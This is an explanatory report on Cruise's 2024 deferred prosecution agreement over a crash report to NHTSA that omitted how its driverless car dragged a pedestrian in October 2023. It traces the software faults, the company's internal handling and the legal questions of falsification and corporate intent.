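# Cruise's 2024 deferred prosecution agreement over a false crash report to NHTSA

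## What happened on October 2, 2023, and what did Cruise have to report?

In November 2024 Cruise, a self-driving car company controlled by General Motors, accepted responsibility for submitting a false crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety. The report omitted that a driverless Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced the settlement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The office filed one criminal charge and deferred it for three years, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

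The charge was a criminal information, which a prosecutor files directly, without a grand jury indictment. A deferred prosecution agreement is a contract that puts such a charge on hold. If the defendant meets the terms for the agreed period, prosecutors drop the charge; if not, they can take it to court. The defendant normally has to admit the facts first. In a Justice Department agreement with a different company in Maryland, for example, the company accepted the prosecutors' statement of facts as true and agreed that they could use it as evidence if the case went ahead.

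Seven weeks earlier, Cruise had also signed a consent order with NHTSA, a civil settlement that has the force of an order. The *Consent Order* dealt with the same omission and carried a separate $1.5 million penalty. It released Cruise only from civil penalties over its crash reports, so prosecutors could still bring a criminal case.

### Cruise and GM in 2023

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013 and had about 40 engineers when GM bought it in 2016. By 2023 it had nearly 4,000 employees. According to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...* (Mathews, 2024), GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board.

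Much of what is publicly known about the crash and its aftermath comes from a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired in October 2023 to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator, along with an analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Quinn Emanuel found that GM owned about 79 percent of Cruise's holding company, but that Cruise largely ran itself.

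Cruise began offering driverless taxi rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022, using electric cars it had built on the Chevrolet Bolt. It then obtained permits for Phoenix and began pursuing a service in Austin. Officials in San Francisco, its home city, complained repeatedly about Cruise cars that sat disabled in traffic or blocked transit vehicles. Mathews reported that Cruise employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready for so many streets. By Cruise's own count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before one was involved in injuring a pedestrian.

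### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car was waiting at a red light at 5th and Market Streets, in the right of two southbound lanes. A Nissan Sentra with a human driver waited beside it in the left lane. When the light turned green, both cars crossed Market Street. On the far side, a woman was walking across the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

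The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking. At that moment, according to Exponent, the Cruise software was tracking both her and the Nissan correctly but did not predict that either would enter the Cruise car's path. She went over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed face down in the Cruise car's lane, less than a second before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car began to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before contact, slowing from 19.1 mph to 18.6. Its left front wheel ran over her.

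About 1.8 seconds after hitting her, the car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then drove toward the side of the road with the woman underneath, in what Cruise called a pullover maneuver and prosecutors call the "secondary movement". It reached 7.7 mph and covered about 20 feet before its final stop, nearly nine seconds after the first contact. The Nissan's driver had fled. An ambulance took the woman to a hospital in critical condition. She survived, and the hospital later discharged her.

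Exponent found that the car moved again because its software misjudged which part of the car had been hit. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity, partly from the point of impact, and chose how to stop accordingly. It located the impact using what the car's sensors had been tracking just before. But the woman was lying almost entirely out of view of the lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. They could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it and classed the collision as a side impact. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car leaves traffic before parking.

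Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the software's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and searched for another. Exponent treated the map error as a contributing factor and the side-impact error as the root cause. It ruled out failure to recognize the object as a person as a cause. The software did intermittently fail to identify her in the last seconds before impact, but this did not affect its choice of how to stop. For that choice, it handled every object other than a motor vehicle or other large object as it would a pedestrian.

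The car finally stopped because of a mismatch in its wheel sensors, not because it had identified the woman it was dragging. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the system classified this as a malfunction and stopped the car immediately. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not identify or track them. Cruise staff in Arizona monitored the fleet remotely, but Mathews reported that the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second clip of the crash reached their screens.

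Exponent worked for Cruise, depended on Cruise's data, and did not have time to examine every part of the software, but not all of its findings favored Cruise. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman after the Nissan threw her into the lane, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also found that the Cruise car stopped completely, then pulled over, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

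The police found the Nissan's driver "most at fault" for the first collision. Cruise's software alone caused the pullover, which made it the part of the crash that a regulator looking for defects in self-driving cars most needed to know about.

### What NHTSA required companies to report

In June 2021, NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report specified crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. NHTSA issued it under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allows the agency to order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The order applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names in an attached list and serves with the order. Cruise was on the list, in care of its chief legal officer, and GM was listed separately.

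The version in force on the night of the crash was NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). It applied to crashes on public roads in which the automated system had been engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The tightest deadlines covered crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For those, a company owed NHTSA:

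- a first report within one calendar day of receiving notice of the crash (the one-day report);
- an updated report on the tenth day (the ten-day report);
- a further update by the 15th of the following month whenever it received notice of materially new or different information.

Under NHTSA's definition, a company had "notice" of a crash as soon as it heard about it from any source and in any form, whether or not it had checked the facts. Cruise had notice that night, since it was paging its employees within 20 minutes. The one-day report was therefore due on October 3.

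With a deadline that short, companies often have to report before they know everything. The order allowed for this by requiring them to supply the information they had and add the rest later. Each update had to be complete in itself and could not rely on an earlier report to fill a gap. A company that discovered an error was supposed to contact NHTSA as soon as possible and identify the correction in its next report. So an incomplete first report was not in itself a breach, as long as it included what the company knew at the time.

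The form asked for some standard facts and a narrative. NHTSA later quoted the instruction for the narrative in the consent order: "Provide a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". This instruction is hard to read as excluding the pullover maneuver, since it covers the dragging whether that was part of the crash or came after it.

The order warned that failure to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" could bring civil penalties of up to $26,315 per violation per day, capped at about $131.6 million for a related series of violations. The Justice Department could also sue to compel a response, it said. The order did not mention prosecution, and the criminal charge against Cruise came under a separate federal law.

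NHTSA has since relaxed the timetable. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 16, 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. It also drops the fixed ten-day report and requires an update only when a company receives materially new or different information. The narrative requirement remains, and NHTSA's public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, still describes the narrative as covering events before, during and after the crash. In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the order in its current form for now and was planning to turn it into a regulation.

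### California suspends the permits

Two California agencies also regulated Cruise. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permits Cruise needed to test and deploy its cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission controlled whether it could carry passengers. On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and with no set end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

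According to Mathews, the California DMV suspended Cruise on the grounds that its cars were not safe for public operation and that it had misrepresented safety information. The second ground concerned a meeting on October 3. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw there ended when the car first stopped, that Cruise did not disclose any further movement, and that the department learned of the pullover only from another government agency. The DMV received the missing footage on October 13.

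Cruise's employees disputed part of this. They told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, a 45-second, nine-camera recording that shows the dragging. The law firm thought the evidence favored their account of which video they played, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview anyone at the DMV. More importantly, it was undisputed that nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging in words.

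On the day of the suspension, Cruise published an account saying that the car had tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues". CalMatters (2023) reported that the utilities commission also suspended Cruise's passenger service. Cruise soon took its whole US fleet off the road, including the cars with human drivers.

The main dates from the crash to the agreement are:

- **October 2, 2023:** The Nissan and then the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and the Cruise car drags her.
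- **October 3, 2023:** Cruise meets NHTSA and the DMV and files its one-day report, which omits the dragging.
- **October 11, 2023:** Cruise files its ten-day report, with the same omission.
- **October 24, 2023:** The DMV suspends Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits.
- **November 3, 2023:** Cruise files an updated report, the first under the Standing General Order to describe the dragging.
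- **January 25, 2024:** Cruise makes the Quinn Emanuel report public.
- **September 26, 2024:** NHTSA and Cruise sign the consent order.
- **November 14, 2024:** Prosecutors file the criminal information and announce the deferred prosecution agreement.

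## How did the dragging come to be left out of the reports?

Nearly eleven hours before Cruise filed its one-day report, one of its engineers told colleagues that the car had driven on with the woman underneath it. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know this. Before the report went to NHTSA, both lawyers who received his draft knew that the car had moved again.

### How Quinn Emanuel investigated

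The hour-by-hour account comes mostly from the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise gave the law firm unlimited access to staff and records. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and internal chat messages on Slack.

Quinn Emanuel had Cruise and GM as joint clients and did not interview any regulators, so its account of what people said in meetings depends on one side's memories and notes. Its interviews with that side were also incomplete. Cruise announced in December 2023 that it was laying off 24 percent of its staff, and four contractors who had been at the crash scene either declined to talk or did not reply. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, but it was still reviewing documents when it delivered the report and warned that its findings might change.

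In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) also pointed out that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about GM's, even though GM had pushed Cruise to correct the record. The strongest evidence is the messages and meeting notes from October 3, which employees wrote before they had to explain a dispute with regulators.

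### What Cruise knew by the morning of October 3

The first signs of the dragging were on the street, where a contractor saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. He took more than 100 photos and videos, some of which showed a trail of blood along the car's path. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had some understanding of the dragging. The photos and videos were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 a.m. onward, but its logs do not show who looked at which files. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging on the night of the crash.

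Managers were preoccupied with the press that night. Early news stories and a fire department statement blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise already had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman first, but it ended before the pullover maneuver. In an online "war room", senior staff discussed how to get the evidence about the Nissan to reporters. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a statement that did not mention the dragging, and its communications staff drafted a line for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

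The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received an alert until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. The director of systems integrity, an engineer, worked out what had happened without the video, from Cruise's remote assistance center data. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in the war room's Slack channel, which had 77 members at the time, that the car had stopped almost level with the Nissan and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague then asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, and the director answered, "I believe so", according to a transcript in the blogger Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report.

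At 6:00 a.m., more than 100 people joined a meeting of Cruise's crisis management team, which discussed the dragging. During the meeting, the chief operating officer messaged six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths. According to Luu's transcription, the chief executive responded by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

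The senior leadership team discussed the dragging again at 6:45. One participant told Quinn Emanuel: "We knew the vehicle came to a stop, then accelerated again." But the team was deciding whether to amend the press statement, and it decided not to. One interviewee said they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. The vice president for communications reasoned that regulators would get the full video and that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". His staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop.

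### The call with NHTSA

Cruise emailed NHTSA at 7:25 a.m. to offer a briefing. Before the call, NHTSA replied with the topics it wanted to cover, which included how the car had moved "leading to the incident and following impact". It also asked whether the car or a remote operator could tell that someone was under the vehicle.

The six employees who met at 9:05 to prepare expected the dragging to come up. According to one employee's notes, a deputy general counsel called it the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain "that we moved, and why". The team considered where to end the video and decided to play all of it, so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball". They would then wait for questions, an approach several employees described to Quinn Emanuel as "the video speaks for itself". But in the talking points, the deputy general counsel was to tell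 NHTSA that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response.

The call with NHTSA ran from 10:30 to 11:00 a.m., with six people on each side. Cruise's director of systems integrity shared the video from his home computer, and a poor connection made it freeze or go blank. He tried to play it two or three times. At least two interviewees said that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the Cruise employees whom Quinn Emanuel interviewed agreed that NHTSA had not seen the full video clearly.

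One remark may have made matters worse. While the group was discussing how rescuers had wanted the car to stay put, someone said that nobody would want to move the car while a pedestrian was trapped beneath it. Two interviewees attributed the remark to the director of systems integrity and remembered a NHTSA official repeating it. A third thought the official had said it first. Quinn Emanuel accepted that the remark was probably about the rescue, but Cruise employees later recognized that, without a clarification, NHTSA could have believed the car had never moved with the pedestrian underneath.

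Cruise's team knew straight away that the car's later movement had not come up, and they marked the question about it "not discussed" in their talking points. The managing counsel, who had been on the call, told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected NHTSA to have questions once Cruise sent the full video.

### The one-day report

The paralegal sent his draft at 11:30 a.m. to the deputy general counsel, the managing counsel (his supervisor) and a communications director. Cruise's policy required approval from the deputy general counsel and the communications director. The deputy general counsel was attending Cruise's briefing for the California DMV, which also started at 11:30.

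Quinn Emanuel listed three changes to the draft:

- Cruise added that the woman had passed "completely" through its car's lane before the Nissan hit her.
- It replaced "launching" with "deflecting" to describe how the Nissan had put her in front of the Cruise car.
- It removed a line saying that there was no damage to the Cruise car.

Nobody discussed whether to include the pullover maneuver or the dragging. The edits are small, but they suggest that somebody read the narrative closely enough to worry about individual words.

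Cruise got stronger evidence of the dragging in the three hours between the draft and the filing. At 12:05 and again at 12:40 p.m., engineers showed managers a chart of the car's movements and explained that the car had dragged the woman. They also asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a software fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. At 1:40 Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, using an upload link that the agency had emailed as the morning call was ending. At 2:37 the paralegal filed the one-day report, which did not mention the dragging.

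Less than an hour later, Cruise met San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and this time the video played properly. The officials noticed the car's second movement and asked for replays. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. This exchange is the best evidence that Cruise could rely on the video to show officials the dragging, although viewers could still miss it. The video was silent, and the dragging appeared in one of nine camera views. The vice president who had presented it to the mayor's office that morning said she first noticed the car moving again while the video was playing.

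None of this explains why Cruise left the dragging out of its written report. NHTSA asked for a description of the crash on its form, and Cruise's engineers could have supplied a detailed one by early afternoon.

### The ten-day report

Cruise's procedure for the ten-day report made the omission even harder to catch. The paralegal alone decided whether there was anything new to add. He needed approval for any additions, but he could refile the old narrative without anyone reviewing it.

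The paralegal asked three colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates to the incident, "in particular, any status on the ped?" An employee who dealt with the police answered, "Unfortunately no". The employee later told Quinn Emanuel that he had meant only the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. The paralegal checked the incident database, found no updates and filed the report without consulting anyone in legal or government affairs. The report stated that there were "no updates related to this incident" since October 3 and repeated the original narrative.

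By then the allegation was public. On October 5 a *Forbes* reporter had asked Cruise about a San Francisco supervisor's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise decided not to respond, and the magazine published the claim the next day.

### NHTSA complains and GM presses for a correction

On October 12 a NHTSA official phoned to say that the agency planned to investigate the crash along with three other incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians. Cruise's government affairs staff met the official the next day and objected. Their talking points called such investigations "punitive" and stressed that Cruise had briefed NHTSA within hours and provided video.

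Some of those present told Quinn Emanuel that the official had responded by saying Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging on October 3 and NHTSA had learned of it only by watching the video. According to one employee's notes, the official also said that many at the agency were concerned "that you didn't stay stopped". NHTSA opened its investigation on October 16.

Cruise now had an explicit complaint from its regulator, but it did not correct its crash reports for another three weeks. The pressure to correct them came from GM. Cruise's chief legal officer had not reviewed either report. After speaking with GM, he asked for a copy of the first one and asked whether any later report mentioned the second movement. An employee told him that the next update was due on November 15 and that the team had not discussed adding the movement to it.

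The chief legal officer wanted to file early and wrote on November 1 that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate". The managing counsel disagreed. He saw no need to include the dragging in the crash report because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall notice. After more urging from GM, the chief legal officer had the dragging added. In the update it filed on November 3, Cruise added a sentence saying that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", without giving a distance or speed.

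### Did the form cover only the collision?

Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that the first report had not needed to mention the dragging. They thought the narrative field required a description only of the collision itself, not of what the car did afterward.

The managing counsel made a similar argument in late October, after an employee submitted a question about the omission for a company-wide meeting. He wrote in a draft answer that the reporting requirement existed to notify NHTSA of crashes, that Cruise had followed its usual practice, and that it had already shown NHTSA the full video. The deputy general counsel approved the answer, but the chief legal officer did not use it at the meeting.

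Quinn Emanuel rejected this reading because the form explicitly called for "post-crash details". The employee who had set up Cruise's system for reporting to NHTSA, and who was on vacation when the crash happened, also thought the dragging belonged in the report. Cruise's own narrative undermines the argument too, because it described the woman's path across the road and the Nissan hitting her, both of which happened before the Cruise car touched anyone. The managing counsel himself had written on October 3 that the video cut out, which weakens the claim that NHTSA had already seen the full video.

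His point about usual practice has more support. According to NHTSA's consent order, Cruise reviewed its past crash reports and added necessary details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This suggests that Cruise had filed incomplete narratives before, though that does not make the reading correct.

### Where the accounts differ

Prosecutors, NHTSA and Quinn Emanuel agree on the main sequence of events but not on every detail. The body of Quinn Emanuel's report dates the ten-day report October 10, but NHTSA and Quinn Emanuel's own timeline, which Luu summarized, date it October 11. October 11 is the better date because NHTSA received the report and Cruise signed the consent order that gives that date. The same timeline dates the corrected report November 2, while NHTSA and the body of Quinn Emanuel's report date it November 3.

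The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California attributed the failure to show the dragging on the NHTSA call to technical difficulties. Its announcement did not mention the pause that some interviewees described or the November correction. It gave the dragging distance as "over 20 feet", while the other two accounts give approximately 20 feet.

Cruise gave NHTSA the video and filed the one-day report on the afternoon of October 3. Prosecutors wrote only that both happened on the same day, but NHTSA specified that the video came first. That order is partly in Cruise's favor, because NHTSA already had the footage when the incomplete report arrived. But it also means that Cruise had the footage available when it filed the report.

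NHTSA asserted that Cruise was aware of the dragging when it filed both reports. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had heard about it by the morning of October 3, but reported that the paralegal who filed the first report said he was unaware of it at the time. NHTSA's assertion and the paralegal's account can both be true, because Cruise could be aware of the dragging through other employees.

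### Management and culture

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. "There was no captain of the ship", it wrote. Different employees attended different briefings on October 3, and some did not know about the dragging. The chief legal officer said he did not know about it when he met the DMV. Senior leaders never brought the teams together afterward to compare what the regulators had asked. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but one interviewee said staff had "aborted" it because it took too much manual work. The chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash.

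The chief executive was closely involved in the argument over who had caused the collision, so Quinn Emanuel's further description of the senior leaders as disengaged is only partly right. He joined the war room around midnight, wanted to approve every video and statement for the media, and cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman. But nobody of similar rank took charge of informing the regulators.

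The law firm criticized Cruise's lawyers for leaving the crash reports to a paralegal with little oversight. It recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every report before filing. That review would have addressed a weakness in the procedure on October 3, when the draft went to lawyers and a communications director but not to the engineers who had analyzed the crash.

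Luu was less critical of Cruise, arguing that the behavior Quinn Emanuel condemned was normal in the technology industry and probably more transparent than at most major tech companies. He saw a clash between the culture of tech companies and that of safety-critical industries. That may well explain why Cruise's staff thought a video was enough. But Cruise, unlike most tech companies, had to give a federal regulator a written account of an injury within a day.

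In the blog post *Cruise Releases Third-Party Findings Regarding October 2*, Cruise accepted Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and promised to act on all the firm's recommendations. Nine people had left in December 2023 over the company's response to the crash, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. The chief executive, chief product officer and vice president for communications had also left. Cruise created a chief safety officer position, and GM sent experienced managers to support the teams that dealt with regulators and the press.

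## What was Cruise charged with, and did it admit an intent to mislead?

Prosecutors charged Cruise with one crime, providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation of the crash. Cruise admitted and accepted responsibility for that charge, which includes the intent. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The two positions are hard to reconcile, partly because prosecutors did not say in their announcement whose intent they meant.

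### The charge

Cruise was charged under section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), a law firm's survey of corporate criminal settlements. The case is *United States v. Cruise, LLC*, No. 3:24-cr-00572-SI, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors announced on November 14, 2024 that they had filed the criminal information that day. Gibson Dunn dates the agreement November 15, and Lee (2024), in *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*, also says the court documents were filed on November 15. The agreement probably reached the court's docket a day after the charge.

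Congress passed section 1519 in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its response to the Enron accounting scandal. An individual can get up to 20 years in prison for violating it, while a company can only be fined or put on probation. The full text appears in Counsel Stack's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*. At a trial over the one-day report, prosecutors would have had to prove each of these elements beyond a reasonable doubt:

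- There was a "record, document, or tangible object". The one-day report was clearly a document. The Supreme Court narrowed this part of the section in 2015, when it ruled that a fish was not a "tangible object", but that ruling did not affect written reports.
- Someone falsified the document, made a false entry in it, or used it to conceal or cover something up. Cruise's narrative left out the dragging.
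- That person acted knowingly. The paralegal who filed the report said he did not know about the dragging, so prosecutors would have needed to look beyond him.
- The person intended to "impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation or the proper administration of a matter.
- The matter was within the jurisdiction of a federal agency. Vehicle safety is NHTSA's job.

An intent to influence NHTSA's investigation was enough for the charge, because the intent element lists alternatives joined by "or". Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone wanted to stop the investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California also used the verb "influence" in its headline, which refers to a false report "To Influence A Federal Investigation".

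### Can an omission make a report false?

When prosecutors announced the case, they objected to what Cruise's narrative left out and did not point to a false sentence in it. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrote that the omission made the report "inaccurate and incomplete in light of NHTSA's requirements".

The reference to NHTSA's requirements is important because silence is not usually a crime unless the law requires someone to speak. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court considered an official's conviction for concealing information from government ethics and oversight staff. The court found no legal duty to disclose it, according to a summary of a later case by Midpage (2012), a legal research service. Cruise would have had trouble using that argument because the Standing General Order required it to report the crash and the form specified what to describe.

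The later case, *United States v. Sanford, Ltd.*, is closer to Cruise's situation. Prosecutors accused a fishing company and two engineers of failing to record oily waste in a ship's official record book. The defendants argued that the pollution law did not cover such omissions, but the trial court refused to dismiss the charges under that law. It also let the section 1519 charges proceed, but the defendants had challenged those only for combining several offenses in one count, so the court did not decide whether an omission falsifies a record under section 1519.

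Two appeals court rulings that Midpage lists, *Schmeltz* (2011) and *Moyer* (2012), were also about how to count offenses. They treat the falsified document as the offense, not each false entry in it. By that logic, a jury could consider whether Cruise's report as a whole gave a false account of the crash, even if every sentence in it was accurate. This is an inference from rulings on a different question, but the wording of section 1519 supports it, because "conceals" and "covers up" would add little to "falsifies" if the section applied only to untrue statements.

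In the notice for its webinar about the case, *Do the Charges Fit the Crime?* (2025), the law firm Dykema raised the possibility that courts would limit section 1519 after *Fischer v. United States*. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Fischer*, which arose from the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, limited another obstruction provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to conduct that impairs records, documents or other things used in an official proceeding. *Fischer* would probably not have helped Cruise much, because the defendants in the Capitol cases objected that their conduct had nothing to do with documents, while the whole case against Cruise was about a document it had given to an agency.

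### The missing investigation and the video

Cruise would have had a weak defense in arguing that NHTSA did not open its formal investigation until October 16, after the company had filed both reports. Section 1519 also covers the "proper administration" of an agency's business, which includes collecting crash reports, and it extends to records falsified "in relation to or contemplation of" a matter. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to show that a federal investigation existed or was even likely.

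In *Marinello v. United States* (2018), a case about a tax obstruction law, the Supreme Court set a stricter test that required a link to a proceeding that was under way or at least reasonably foreseeable. Cruise could have cited that ruling, but the facts were against the company even under that test, because NHTSA was asking about the car's movement after the impact before Cruise filed anything.

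The full video, which NHTSA received about an hour before the one-day report, is a better argument for Cruise. The report was still inaccurate, and Cruise could still have been convicted, because Section 1519 does not require a false record to fool anyone. But the video is evidence against an intent to mislead, since someone who wants to hide a fact from an agency does not normally send the agency a recording of it first.

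Prosecutors could have answered that the employee who sent the video and the employees responsible for the report may have had different purposes, and that a written account shapes what people look for in a silent recording with nine camera views. Intent would still have been the hardest part of the case to prove, because the U.S. Attorney's Office accepted in its announcement that Cruise's employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging that morning.

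### Why Quinn Emanuel found no intent to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging at each of its October 3 meetings by playing the full video, which goes further than finding no proof of deception.

In support, employees cited the copy of the video they had sent NHTSA and their open discussion with San Francisco officials. They also said the California Public Utilities Commission had turned down an offer to watch the video. Someone running a cover-up would be unlikely to offer the evidence to so many agencies.

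Quinn Emanuel also gave an innocent explanation for Cruise's silence. It said the company's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision, and that they carried this focus into their dealings with regulators, talking about the Nissan and leaving out other important facts.

This explanation fits the evidence about the meetings reasonably well, but it is less convincing for the written reports. Relying on the video to show the dragging could work only if officials watched it, and Cruise's staff knew by late morning that NHTSA had not seen all of it. Yet nobody made sure the report due that day mentioned the dragging, and the managing counsel still opposed adding it a month later.

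The fixation on the Nissan could even help prosecutors. If an employee left out the dragging because it would distract NHTSA from the other driver's role, prosecutors could describe that as an intent to influence the investigation, though Cruise might call it proper emphasis. The messages that Quinn Emanuel made public don't settle the matter, because none shows anyone deciding to keep the dragging out of the one-day report.

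### Whose intent counts?

Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad, federal courts have held companies criminally responsible for the acts and intent of employees who act within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee does not have to be senior. Cruise could therefore be guilty if one lawyer or manager intended to mislead, even if its chief executive and the other hundred people who knew about the dragging did not.

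To prove intent, prosecutors would still have needed one person who both knew about the dragging and had a part in the report. Courts have sometimes let juries add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), for example, an appeals court approved that approach for a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions. On that basis, Cruise knew about the dragging because its engineers did, whatever the paralegal knew. Intent is harder to establish this way. If the engineers knew but had no part in the report, and the paralegal wrote the report but did not know, combining their knowledge would not show that Cruise intended to mislead.

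The closest thing to evidence of intent is that the two lawyers who received the draft both knew the car had moved again. But Quinn Emanuel found no discussion of whether to include the dragging. The lawyers may have let the incomplete report through out of carelessness, because they sincerely misread the form, or because they wanted to keep the dragging out.

The U.S. Attorney's Office announcement and Gibson Dunn's account do not show whether the agreement's statement of facts attributes the intent to particular employees, to a department or only to Cruise as a company. The announcement uses the word "intent" in describing the charge, but its account of the facts covers only what Cruise's employees said, showed and filed. It does not identify anyone who decided to omit the dragging or give a motive. Gibson Dunn cites pages 15 to 23 of the agreement for the false-record allegation and does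 not name anyone either.

### Can both conclusions be right?

Different standards of proof cannot explain the disagreement. Where memories conflicted, Quinn Emanuel relied on the "preponderant weight" of the evidence, meaning what was more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires more, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence did not show an intent to mislead under Quinn Emanuel's standard, it should not have been enough to convict.

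Part of the explanation may be that the two inquiries had different subjects. Cruise and GM had asked Quinn Emanuel to find out whether Cruise played NHTSA the complete video and whether it disclosed the dragging. The firm also examined the written reports, but its main finding about intent concerned the October 3 meetings, while the criminal charge concerned a false record. Cruise's employees could have meant to show officials the dragging that morning even if someone else was content to leave it out of the written report that afternoon.

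Prosecutors probably had different evidence from Quinn Emanuel too. Quinn Emanuel did not interview regulators, while the FBI and the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, ran the criminal investigation. Liedtke (2024), in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*, reported on the Justice Department's inquiry the day after Cruise released the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise made witnesses available to prosecutors, shared some privileged documents and provided information they could not otherwise have obtained. Prosecutors may have found a message or a witness that supported a different conclusion, but they did not mention one in their announcement.

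The bargain itself may explain more than either of these, because a company can have good reasons to accept a charge it might have beaten at trial. Gibson Dunn describes such agreements as a way to avoid the severe consequences of a conviction for a company, its shareholders and its employees. No grand jury reviewed the charge, no witness faced cross-examination, and no jury had to decide what anyone intended. The admission is still evidence, since Cruise had experienced lawyers and knew its own records better than anyone. But it is better evidence that the report was false, which the documents confirm independently, than of what any particular employee was thinking.

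### What the admission means

Cruise had taken a different position seven weeks earlier, in its September consent order with NHTSA. The agency asserted that Cruise's reports contained material omissions, while Cruise asserted that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024). A civil settlement can leave such a disagreement unresolved, but in the criminal case Cruise "admits and accepts responsibility for the charge in the information", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. That admission conflicts with Cruise's claim of good faith if both apply to the same report and the same people, because knowingly falsifying a record to influence an investigation is incompatible with good faith.

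Cruise made the admission without pleading guilty, and it has not been convicted. The admission would matter most if Cruise broke the agreement and prosecutors pursued the charge again. It applies only to Cruise, so an employee who faced charges could still deny intending to mislead, and prosecutors would have to prove the whole case against that person.

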